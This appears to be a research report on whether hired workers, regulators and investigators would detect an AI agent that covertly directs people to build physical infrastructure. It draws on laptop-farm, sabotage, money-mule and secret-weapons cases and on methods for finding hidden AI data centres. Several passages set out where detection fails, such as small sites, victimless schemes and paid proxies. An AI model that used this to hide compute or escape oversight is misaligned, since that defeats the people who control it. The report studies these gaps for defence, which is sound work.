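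These were short sessions with a robot in the room and researchers responsible for everyone's safety. They provide little evidence of how people would respond to an employer who sends messages and pays wages for months. They also measured compliance, not reporting, and someone who refuses an odd instruction may go home without telling anyone. In an experiment closer to a covert buildup, researchers would hire people for ordinary jobs, add a few harmless but inexplicable instructions, and record how many asked why and how many told a third party. The experiment would need careful ethical review, since the workers could not know its purpose in advance.

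An AI can also present itself as a human manager. Some applicants to Luna's shop did not realise at first that they were talking to an AI, so any extra suspicion they had of AIs would not have helped them.

### When ignorance is a defence

The law affects whether a worker wants to know more. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who unknowingly carries out part of a crime may bear no guilt, and the law treats whoever used them as the perpetrator. Krook, who mainly discusses UK law, cites an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife.

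Krook applies this to crimes in which an AI agent hires people. He considers five scenarios:

- an agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction;
- a user who deliberately orders a crime;
- a user whom nobody can identify;
- a group of users;
- a team of several agents.

In each scenario he asks whether the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired worker would be liable, which makes 20 combinations of actor and scenario.

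| Outcome under present law | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Clearly liable | 1 |
| Liable only with the necessary knowledge, intent or negligence | 10 |
| Not liable | 9 |

The only clear case of liability is a user who deliberately has an agent commit a crime. Krook concludes that the law has a serious gap, but his tally somewhat overstates it, because five of the nine combinations without liability concern the AI agent itself, which present law cannot punish in any scenario. The division between the other categories is also a little arbitrary. Krook seems to count a developer whose liability is "very unlikely" as not liable, but developers whose liability is "unlikely" as depending on the facts.

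In all five scenarios, a hired worker is guilty of helping with a crime only if they know at least the essential facts that make it one. A painter who has no reason to wonder about a building is therefore safe. However, a painter who suspects a crime and decides not to ask may be guilty, because a court may treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

This doctrine gives workers mixed incentives. Workers who stay incurious have little to fear from the law, so the doctrine does nothing to encourage questions. Once they become suspicious, they have a good reason to stop work and report, since continuing could make them guilty. But reporting also identifies them to the police as the people who did the work. Krook notes that when the user can't be identified, the worker may be the only person the police can find, and the police may be keen to hold someone responsible.

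Krook expects courts to develop a duty of care for people who take jobs from AI agents. These workers would have to take reasonable steps to make sure the agent's orders were lawful. Someone who accepted a huge, unexplained money transfer without checking could be negligent. He also proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty intent, for workers who take risks that are common knowledge.

A duty to ask questions could produce more reports, particularly if it were limited to obvious warning signs. Strict liability could produce fewer, because a worker who is liable regardless of what they knew might well keep quiet after discovering the truth. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting anyone who reports promptly and stops taking part.

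### Channels and legal protection

A worker who decides to speak up still needs somewhere to report and some protection from retaliation. Both depend heavily on the worker's status and country.

| Worker | Likely first channel | Protection in the United States | Protection in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Supervisor, internal hotline or regulator | Separate laws for particular subjects | The whistleblower directive |
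| Contractor | Client, own firm or police | Some of the same laws | The same directive |
| Gig worker | Platform or police | Little employment protection | The same directive, if the report arises from their work |
| AI company employee | Internal safety channel or regulator | Some state protection, mainly in California | The same directive, including for breaches of the AI Act |

The European Union has the more uniform system. Directive 2019/1937 protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, job applicants, former staff and people who work for subcontractors. They can report to a public authority without telling the company first. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, but they don't have to prove it. A company that dismisses someone after a report has to show that it had another reason.

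The directive requires internal reporting channels only for companies that have at least 50 workers or are in certain regulated businesses, so a small workshop would probably not have one. It also covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, money laundering, nuclear safety and the environment, although member states can add others. An electrician who thinks a building is strange, but can't say what rule it might break, may not qualify for protection.

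The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed separate laws on subjects such as workplace safety, securities fraud and nuclear power, each with its own deadlines and definitions. Many protect only employees, which leaves out a gig worker whom the platform classes as an independent contractor. Such a worker could lose the next job without being unlawfully dismissed.

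Some federal protections apply more widely. It is a crime to retaliate against anyone, including by interfering with their livelihood, for truthfully telling a law enforcement officer about a possible federal offence, but the worker has to rely on a prosecutor to bring the case. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets employees and contractors disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. A confidentiality clause in a carpenter's contract therefore can't lawfully prevent such a report, though few carpenters are likely to know this.

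Money can be an incentive too. The US Treasury can pay people who report money laundering or sanctions violations between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, if those penalties exceed $1 million. A bookkeeper who traced a project's funds to a sanctioned company could qualify, but a driver who had only delivered a suspicious crate would not.

Staff at AI companies can come across a covert buildup in the conversations they review. If managers close the account and tell nobody, the reviewer may be the only person willing to take the matter further.

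California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some of these people since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. The risks the act covers include a model escaping its developer's control, if the potential harm is large enough.

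But the act's main protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who labels flagged conversations would probably not qualify, and neither would an engineer who found the evidence by chance during other work. The act also focuses on dangers from the developer's own activities, so it is less clear whether it protects someone who reports a customer's suspicious purchases.

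A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people, protecting both employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities or violations of the law involving AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to breaches of the act from August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025.

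These newer channels are for people who know they are dealing with an AI system. An electrician who thinks an ordinary company hired them would have no reason to contact the AI Office, and would more likely mention the strange workshop to a colleague or call the local police.

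## How remotely directed helpers have been caught

People already run schemes in which a distant organiser hires strangers online, sends them instructions and pays them by the task. Police have exposed enough of these schemes to show which checks uncovered them and how long that took. These cases are the closest record of what an AI directing a physical buildup would attempt, although the organisers were human and wanted to make money or cause damage rather than build something.

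### Laptop hosts for North Korean workers

North Korea has thousands of skilled IT workers, many of them based in China and Russia, who use stolen or borrowed American identities to get remote jobs. Most of their wages go to the government, which is under sanctions and short of foreign currency. An American employer usually mails a new employee a laptop and expects it to log in from an American address, so the workers need a helper in the United States to receive it. A home where a helper keeps several of these laptops running is called a laptop farm.

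According to the security firm CrowdStrike, laptop farms solve physical, financial and legal problems that North Korea's remote tech workers can't easily overcome from abroad (quoted in Help Net Security, *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*, 2026). An AI agent would have the same problems.

In September 2026 FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas within five days and seized about 187 devices. A separate indictment in Ohio accuses two American men and ten defendants in China of deceiving more than 70 companies. CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day that month, according to Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*.

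The best-documented host is Christina Chapman. Michigan Public (2025) reports that someone contacted her through LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the American "face" of a company. She was short of money and had been living in a trailer without running water. Joe Hooper, an FBI agent interviewed in AARP's *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, says she had first failed a programming test for another job with the same employer.

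From her home, which was later in Arizona, she set up laptops, installed remote-access software, handled employment forms, deposited wages and sent money abroad. She came to understand that this was illegal and wrote that she could go to federal prison. Hooper says she thought the workers were Chinese, not North Korean. Her assistants knew even less. Sherwood News' *The North Koreans sneaking into American coding jobs* reports that when a worker wanted a security badge collected from an aerospace company, she replied that her assistants did not know about the "borrowed identities".

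There are two accounts of how the FBI found her. In Hooper's account, an employer reviewing its hiring noticed that one employee's addresses did not match and that he seemed to have two LinkedIn profiles. The employer complained to the FBI, which obtained records showing that his laptop and many other computers had gone to an unexpected address.

Sherwood News, drawing on court documents, reports that her address came up several times during an investigation of a wider network. In May 2023 an insurance company blocked a suspicious login to a laptop at her home, switched on the laptop's camera and got a picture of her. These may be two parts of one inquiry. Both involve an employer that failed to spot the false identity when hiring but later noticed something wrong.

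The next month, Chapman posted a TikTok video showing more than ten running laptops. The FBI searched her home in October 2023 and found over 90 laptops. Police arrested her seven months later, and on 24 July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme deceived 309 American businesses, involved 68 stolen identities and generated more than $17 million in revenue. Chapman had to pay a judgment of $176,850, roughly what she had earned.

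Neither account describes a bank raising the first alert, although wages earned under other people's names were going into her bank accounts. The two accounts mention only one or two employers that raised the alarm. Even if 20 more had privately become suspicious, over 90% of the 309 employers would have noticed nothing.

But the number of employers made discovery likely. Suppose each had only a 1% chance of noticing a problem and reporting it. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one did so would be

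1 − 0.99^309 ≈ 96%

A buildup that dealt with ten equally inattentive suppliers would have only about a 10% chance. Chapman's laptops were also all in one house, so a single complaint led agents to the rest.

### How long other laptop schemes lasted

Court records give dates for several other helpers. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, and Court Watch describes a man named Vong, who met his organiser through a game app.

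| Helper | Period of the scheme | Approximate length | How it ended, or what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | 13 months | The FBI searched his home |
| Chapman | 2020 to October 2023 | 3 years | The FBI searched her home |
| Vong | Not given | 4 years | The FBI questioned him |
| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | 4 years | Prosecutors charged him in January 2025 |
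| Two men charged in Ohio (alleged) | 2019 to July 2025 | 6 years | Authorities announced their arrests in October 2026 |

The median scheme lasted four years, much longer than the typical workplace fraud, even though the deceived employers had a strong interest in knowing whom they had hired. The last date in an indictment isn't always the date of discovery, so the actual time to detection could be somewhat shorter or longer.

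These helpers also differed in how much they knew. Prince knew that the workers were abroad and using false identities. Vong told the FBI that his contact, "William", had offered him a legal way to make money in which Vong would apply for programming jobs, William would do the work, and Vong would keep 30% of the pay.

Detection can be much faster when an employer checks before hiring. In June 2025 the security company Nisos (2026) exposed a suspected North Korean applicant by searching public information and asking pointed interview questions. When an interviewer asked how his Florida house had fared in a recent hurricane, he said it was fine, although there had been no hurricane.

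Nisos told the FBI about a suspicious job applicant, pretended to hire him and sent him a monitored laptop, which led to a laptop farm in Florida. NBC News' *He was a perfect hire* reports that his group of about 20 had applied for at least 160,000 jobs and were working for five American companies. Most of those companies were unaware of the fraud until Nisos called. Nisos investigates suspicious people professionally, so its success is weak evidence that an average employer would catch such an applicant.

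News coverage of Chapman's indictment led to further reports. Companies recognised similar employees, and some hosts called the FBI to say that they might be part of such a scheme themselves. These hosts presumably already had the laptops, but the coverage gave them a reason to suspect harm, and they learned from it whom to call. Workers who have doubts often don't report them because they lack one or the other.

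### People recruited for sabotage in Europe

Russian handlers recruit people through Telegram and other online services to commit arson and vandalism in Europe. The Kremlin denies involvement. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) updates a database that the centre keeps with the think tank GLOBSEC. The database lists 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators from February 2022 to February 2026.

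About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence. Money was their main motive, though most of those who travelled abroad for a job received only a few hundred euros. Handlers often began with a simple, badly paid task and offered more money for harder ones, up to arson. According to a think-tank report cited by the British radio station Fosse 107, handlers often promised payment in cryptocurrency, which makes the source of the money harder to trace.

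A painter may know who hired him but see nothing wrong with the work, while a saboteur who sets fire to a truck knows that this is a crime but may not know who ordered it or why. Twenty-five of the perpetrators were 21 or younger, and recruiters lured many of them under false pretences. In one case, handlers advertised an arson job in a white supremacist channel and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. By contrast, all but one of the 26 perpetrators with clear pro-Kremlin views knew they were working for Russian intelligence.

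A case in Latvia shows how long an investigation can take. According to the authorities, Russian handlers arranged for a group of four to be formed there. In autumn 2023 the group set fire to a company involved in a defence project. In early 2024 it prepared to burn a truck with Ukrainian number plates. It also photographed and filmed other possible targets for the handlers. Police detained three suspects in spring 2025, about 18 months after the fire, and the fourth was already in prison for something else. ICCT does not report what led police to them.

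Police can be much quicker. In March 2024, Dylan Earl's group set fire to a London warehouse holding equipment for Ukraine, and police arrested him about three weeks later.

In both cases the authorities learned of the crime from the fire. Earlier checks stopped few attacks. According to *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus*, the database's 2025 edition lists 110 incidents, of which saboteurs carried out 89 and 21 were foiled plots. Prevention therefore succeeded in 19% of known cases, though attempts that came to nothing are probably less likely to become known.

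Recruitment creates many possible witnesses, because everyone who turns down an offer could report it, though it is unclear how many do. Indrek Kannik, who directs a security institute in Estonia, calls this recruitment "trash fishing" in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, because few approaches succeed but each costs very little. An expert quoted by DW complains that Europe pursues the recruits but has not stopped the activity on Telegram.

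### Money mules and reshippers

Like money mules, who pass on stolen money, reshippers pass on goods. They receive parcels at home, often electronics bought with stolen card details, and post them to another address. Some mules and reshippers are accomplices. Others have answered an advert for work from home and believe they are processing payments or inspecting parcels for a real company.

These schemes employ far more people than the other two kinds. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported that a coordinated operation in autumn 2021 identified 18,351 mules and 324 recruiters, or about 57 mules per recruiter, and led to 1,803 arrests.

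In an older case, FBI agents in Nebraska learned in May 2009 of a batch of electronic payments to 46 bank accounts around the United States. Criminals had infected companies' computers with a program called Zeus, stolen their banking passwords and sent the companies' money to mules. Some of the mules thought they had a normal job, while others had opened accounts with false passports. A leader of the scheme was later convicted.

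At the end of September 2010, about 16 months after that alert, US authorities announced charges against dozens of people, many of them mules. Police in Britain and Ukraine also made arrests. Investigators had obtained the group's private chat messages, from which they learned far more about its leaders than they could from the mules. One leader, Vyacheslav Penchukov, still remained free until Swiss police arrested him in 2022.

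The first signal in that case was the victims' missing money, but with parcels it may be an address or a name. An affidavit filed by the Justice Department (2024) describes a group that often had fraud victims address their parcels to "Susan Quinn", though nobody by that name lived at any of the addresses investigators identified. A carrier that compared its delivery records might have noticed parcels for the same name going to several homes, but carriers do not normally look for this.

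Reshippers may realise the job is a scam when their pay doesn't arrive. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte et al., 2015) examined the records of seven reshipping operations and found that organisers typically stopped using a reshipper after about a month, before the first salary was due. An organiser who paid on time would not give helpers this reason to complain.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. He asked airport staff for help and died on the way to hospital. Both women said they thought they were filming a prank for a video show.

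The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, had been hired separately. They said that men posing as producers had paid them in the preceding weeks to play harmless pranks on strangers. If that is true, each prank made the next one seem normal. The pranks might have annoyed a passer-by but would have given them no reason to call the police.

Airport cameras recorded the attack, and police arrested both women within three days. Four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia on the day of the killing and never stood trial.

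No court made a final ruling on what the women knew. Prosecutors argued that they had acted knowingly and pointed out that Huong had hurried to wash her hands. But in March 2019 the prosecution dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, and the next month Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury. Both went home that spring.

If the women's account is true, the case is the strongest example of how little a helper may need to understand. It is weaker evidence about a physical buildup, because the decisive act took a few seconds. Someone who worked on a building for six months would have more time to become suspicious.

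### What failed first

| Case | First known signal | Where it arose | Time to arrest or disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | An employee's details did not match, or a login looked suspicious | Employers, then shipping records | About 3 years after her recruitment |
| Applicant at Nisos | Doubtful background and interview answers | A prospective employer | Before he was really hired |
| Latvian group | Probably the fire | The damaged company | About 18 months after the fire |
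| Zeus mules | Payments to 46 accounts | Payment records | About 16 months after the alert |
| Kim Jong-nam | The attack | The victim, then airport cameras | 2 to 3 days after the attack |

None of the five investigations began because a helper confessed. Helpers came forward in other laptop cases, but only after news reports had described the scheme.

In the Chapman case, employers' checks failed at first but later led to the breakthrough. Employers had many chances to notice something wrong because remote workers log in every day and any login can look suspicious, while a supplier who delivers one machine has no comparable second chance to notice a problem.

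Payments were the first signal only in the mule case, where the money was stolen and its owners wanted it back. Chapman's accounts received wages that employers had paid willingly. Payment records were probably more useful once the FBI had her name, as suspicious-activity reports usually are once investigators have a suspect.

Investigators obtained the organisers' communications late, but they were valuable evidence. After learning of the search, Chapman contacted her handler, who told her to delete their messages. Fortune (2025) reports that she deleted about ten Skype conversations. The FBI recovered the information, and the attempted deletion became further evidence against her.

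### Catching a helper does not catch the organiser

The helper has an address, a bank account and a face on camera, while the organiser may be known only by a false name. When prosecutors charged Chapman in May 2024, they charged three of her contacts as John Does. The US government offered up to $5 million for information about them and a fourth contact, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024). Vong's contact "William" worked from China, and the FBI has never publicly identified him. By May 2026, US courts had sentenced eight laptop hosts in five months, while two North Koreans charged in Prince's case were still fugitives.

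Investigators sometimes reach the intermediaries between the helpers and the people directing them. Polish police arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian accused of managing as many as 871 false identities and helping to run at least three laptop farms. A customer's request to move a laptop from one of his farms to Chapman's linked the two networks. In a Lithuanian arson case, investigators connected attackers from several countries through an intermediary in Spain.

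Reaching the organisers usually requires help from another government. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), notes that money moves faster than cross-border legal cooperation. Russia and North Korea have no interest in handing over people who work for them. An organiser who remains free can recruit again. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the Texas raids to disrupt the North Korean group only briefly.

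A physical buildup could be easier to stop because a half-finished workshop full of machines can't be moved within a week, whereas a host's laptops can be moved to another spare room in that time. If a helper led police to the site, they could seize the equipment and end that project without knowing who had ordered it. The organiser might start again elsewhere, but would have lost the time and money already spent.

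### Schemes that nobody discovered

All of these cases are schemes that eventually failed. Schemes that nobody discovered are missing from the record, so it can't show what share of schemes the checks catch.

ICCT's database gives some idea of how much a record can miss even when researchers are looking. The 2025 edition listed 110 incidents. The update found another 29 from the same period, many of which had become public only after investigations ended. The first edition therefore contained at most

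110 ÷ (110 + 29) ≈ 79%

of the incidents, and the true share must be lower if more come to light. Attribution is another obstacle. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while the database lists 15 incidents in Germany over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but nobody can tell as long as the perpetrators are unknown.

The undetected cases also differ from the known ones. Suppose there are 100 careless schemes and 100 careful ones, and police find 60 of the careless schemes but only 5 of the careful ones. The record then contains 65 schemes, of which 60 (92%) are careless. A reader would wrongly conclude that people who run such schemes nearly always make obvious mistakes, such as posting evidence on TikTok.

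Durations are biased in a similar way. A scheme that began in January 2025 can appear in a record from October 2026 only if someone discovered it within 21 months, so any that will last five years are still missing. Prosecutors may bias the figures upward by publicising large, long-running schemes and settling small ones quietly. The four-year median for laptop helpers could therefore be too high or too low, though the undiscovered schemes are a strong reason to suspect that it is too low.

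### What would be different with an AI organiser

The three kinds of scheme suggest that an AI organiser could find the helpers it needs online, including people under financial pressure who ask few questions. Deliveries to one address would accumulate, as they did at Chapman's house.

Robert McMillan, a reporter interviewed by AARP, explains that searching for phrases from one fake North Korean résumé turns up other fake ones. An AI writing for several front companies might also reuse phrases, which could help expose it. But honest businesses use the same models to write adverts and emails, so similar wording would be weaker evidence than it was with the résumés.

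A covert buildup would probably differ most from these cases in having no victim. Employers found the laptop schemes because they had hired someone under a false identity, banks and companies found the mules because money was missing, and the saboteurs' fires were impossible to overlook. A buildup that paid its workers, bought its goods honestly and damaged nothing would produce none of these signals before it was finished. The cases are therefore a somewhat optimistic guide to how soon anyone would notice, though they would be a better guide if the AI stole its funds or used stolen identities.

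Human organisers can also manage only so many people. One of the workers Chapman helped sent her urgent messages half an hour before a meeting because the remote-access software had stopped working. An AI agent could correspond with hundreds of helpers at once, at any hour, though Luna's forgotten attendance policy suggests it might lose track of what it had told them. With more helpers, more people could notice something. An AI could not attend if an employer insisted on meeting applicants over lunch, but it could pay someone to go, as the North Korean workers already pay other people to sit through interviews for them.

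Tracing a helper back to the organiser would also be different if the organiser were an AI. Unlike a human handler in Pyongyang or Moscow, an AI running on a developer's servers has no government protecting it, and the developer could close its account and give its messages to the police. If the AI ran on private hardware, investigators would have to find the machine, and another copy might be running elsewhere.

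Helpers would also have less information to help them recognise what they were part of, at least at first. The laptop hosts who called the FBI had read about a woman with shelves of laptops and recognised the same setup in their own spare rooms. An electrician fitting out a building for an AI has no similar story to compare the job with, and probably won't until someone uncovers the first such case.

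## How long secret construction and procurement stayed hidden

Secret weapons programmes are a better guide to how long construction can stay hidden than the laptop and sabotage cases, in which helpers received parcels, moved money or set fires but did not build a plant. Inspectors and courts also later worked out roughly when many of the weapons programmes began. Four of the five programmes below were nuclear. The fifth belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that made the nerve agent sarin without state support.

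| Programme | Start | First known warning | Recognition by an authority | Public exposure | Intervention | Source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales | About 1987 | 1995 | About 2000 | Early 2004 | October 2003, seizure of a cargo | Inspectors, then intelligence services |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | By 2005 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | September 2007, air strike | Intelligence services |
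| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | Unclear | Probably 2002 | August 2002 | October 2003, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment | Exiled opposition group, perhaps with help from an intelligence service |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | By 2007 | Early 2009 | September 2009 | October 2009, first inspection | Intelligence services |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant, Japan | 1993 | July 1994 | November 1994 | January 1995 | March 1995, police raid | Neighbours, then a police laboratory |

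The median time from start to recognition is about three years. Aum's plant was recognised in less than two years and Khan's sales in about 13. Several of the dates are estimates. The table also leaves out programmes that nobody has found, so the typical time could well be longer.

### Suspicion without proof

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took home designs for enriching uranium, a step towards making reactor fuel or bombs. He built a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan and later sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

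Frits Veerman, a Dutch colleague of Khan's, became suspicious of him before Khan left the Netherlands. Veerman said he told their employer and got into trouble for it. In 1995 inspectors in Iraq found a record of an offer of nuclear help made in Khan's name, but Pakistan denied it and the inspectors could not settle the matter. British and American intelligence understood much of the network by about 2000, then watched it for three more years, partly to learn who else belonged to it.

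In October 2003 a ship bound for Libya was diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. The Malaysian manufacturer denied wrongdoing and said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. If so, its machinists were working on a nuclear programme in an ordinary factory without knowing it. The operation was well informed but still missed a container, which reached Libya in March 2004.

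American officials later said that they had found a large structure near the Euphrates in satellite images of Syria but couldn't tell what it was, because the Syrians had disguised its shape. Photographs from inside showed what it was in spring 2007, and Israel bombed the site that September. By the definitions used for other checks, the satellites provided coverage, but the detection rate was zero until those photographs were available.

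The Natanz plant became public when an Iranian exile group announced its location at a press conference. The building had stayed secret for about two years, and the enrichment programme behind it, which began in 1985, for about 17. The early research needed only laboratories and a modest number of purchases, while Natanz had halls for tens of thousands of centrifuges. The rules Iran then followed didn't require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so an inspector who compared Iran's declarations with its obligations would have found nothing wrong with the construction itself.

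Fordow was smaller and lay inside a mountain. Western intelligence services watched it for several years before they were confident it was an enrichment plant. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, about the plant only days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly.

How much these delays mattered depends on what the builders had achieved before discovery. Khan had already delivered equipment and designs to several customers, and Aum had already killed people. The American officials said Syria's reactor was close to completion. Only the two Iranian plants became known well before they could serve their intended purpose.

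### What neighbours and police knew about Aum

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s, and Tokyo's authorities recognised it as a religious corporation in August 1989. That November, members broke into the home of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer preparing a class action against the group, and murdered him, his wife and their one-year-old son. Police found an Aum badge in the flat. A few months later, one of the killers anonymously sent police a map showing where the child's body was. Police searched but found nothing, and the case stayed unsolved for almost six years.

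The group also bought land in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji, and put up large buildings there. Residents organised against the group and complained about construction noise and smells. They had seen more of the buildup than anyone else outside the group, but their complaints were easy to dismiss as dislike of a noisy sect.

On 27 June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the group. Eight people died, one of them years later, and more than 500 were injured. Police focused on Yoshiyuki Kōno, who lived next to the release site and whose wife was among the victims. He owned about 20 chemicals for photography, pottery and gardening. Nobody could have made sarin from them, but he remained under suspicion for months.

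In July 1994, villagers in Kamikuishiki reported a stench and dying plants near one of Aum's buildings. Police took soil samples, and by November their laboratory had found traces left by sarin, the first physical evidence connecting the group to the substance used in Matsumoto. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the traces on 1 January 1995. Aum claimed to be the victim of a gas attack and disguised its sarin plant as a place of worship. It invited in a scholar of religion, who believed the disguise and wrote that the building was a place of worship.

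Police raided the site on 22 March, about four months after the laboratory result. Two days earlier, members of the group had released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than a thousand. They had learned that a raid was coming and hoped to disrupt the investigation.

The delay had several causes. Japan's police forces are organised by prefecture, so the Sakamoto murders, the Matsumoto attack and the complaints from the village fell to three different forces, and none was responsible for all of them. Aum's religious status and its habit of suing critics made officials cautious. Japan also had no law against making sarin until parliament passed one in April 1995. Tokyo's police had no clear reason to step in until Aum members abducted a man in the capital at the end of February that year. The police expected to face nerve gas, so they then needed time to obtain protective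 equipment and train with it.

The police could therefore have acted sooner without better detection. They knew about a murder, an informant's letter, a chemical attack and a contaminated field, but had no office responsible for connecting them. A covert buildup directed by an AI would probably leave weaker evidence.

### Looking for undeclared AI data centres

More recently, researchers have studied how governments could find a data centre that somebody wants to keep secret. They usually assume an international agreement to limit AI development, which a country might try to evade by hiding chips. Their work is also relevant to an AI that wants its own computers. But they have no confirmed hidden site to study, so they rely mostly on data centres whose owners make little effort to hide them.

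Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the research institute finds such sites by starting with news and satellite images, then adding building permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one tool among several. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly, and that instruments on the ground can detect underground construction. It also warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from other data centres, and may not always distinguish one from other industrial buildings.

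Size matters most to how long a project stays hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what an outside observer could see at three scales of computing power, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, the group that replied to RAND.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
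|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection fails for data centres below about 10 MW. This estimate rests on one test, in which a classifier that Joshua Clymer built for satellite images found every data centre above that size and none of the four below it. Because the test included only four small sites, the true detection rate for such sites could still be as high as about 50%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

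Electricity records also make large data centres easier to find than small ones. Data centres draw power steadily through the night, when most businesses use less. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to examine each one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much power as the smallest of them. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation to get the records, while a government can buy or take satellite images without asking anyone.

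Advanced AI chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a location. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to known smaller firms. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million may be unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They conclude that an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who could become informants.

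The forecasters of the AI Futures Project are more optimistic. They wrote Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports their estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A comment on the project's post *additional research for plan a* quotes the underlying estimate that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Tracking down 98.5% of chips would leave 1.5% missing, which is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

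Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from their assumptions. Epoch AI worked mostly from public information. The 98.5% figure depends on chipmakers opening their customer records and on both governments wanting the search to succeed. It is also a share of chips, and a small share can be a lot of hardware. Of the 200 million H100-equivalents assumed to exist worldwide in the scenario for early 2029, 0.1% to 1.4% would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

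Estimates of how long detection would take are scarcer. Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether a method works at a given size, not how many months it would need. The Plan A forecasters calculate that a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would take more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That figure is the time available to find the project, not an estimate of how long finding it would take. It also depends on keeping newer and more efficient methods from the project.

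*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) offers an explicit formula for secret nuclear programmes. It adds up, over a planning period, the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that each escapes detection. The detection chance depends on an index that compares the technology for finding programmes with the technology for hiding them:

chance of detection = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4 × index))

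When the two are equally good, the index is zero and the chance is 50%. The chance reaches 90% at an index of about 5.5. The factor of 0.4 comes from the IAEA's target of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material. Inspectors set that target for material they already know about, and it doesn't show how many diversions they actually detect. Natanz and Fordow were undeclared sites, and nobody has measured a detection rate for such sites.

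The paper also calls the total a probability, but the total can exceed 1. With one attempt every two years for ten years and a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, the formula gives 2.5, which makes sense as the expected number of undetected attempts.

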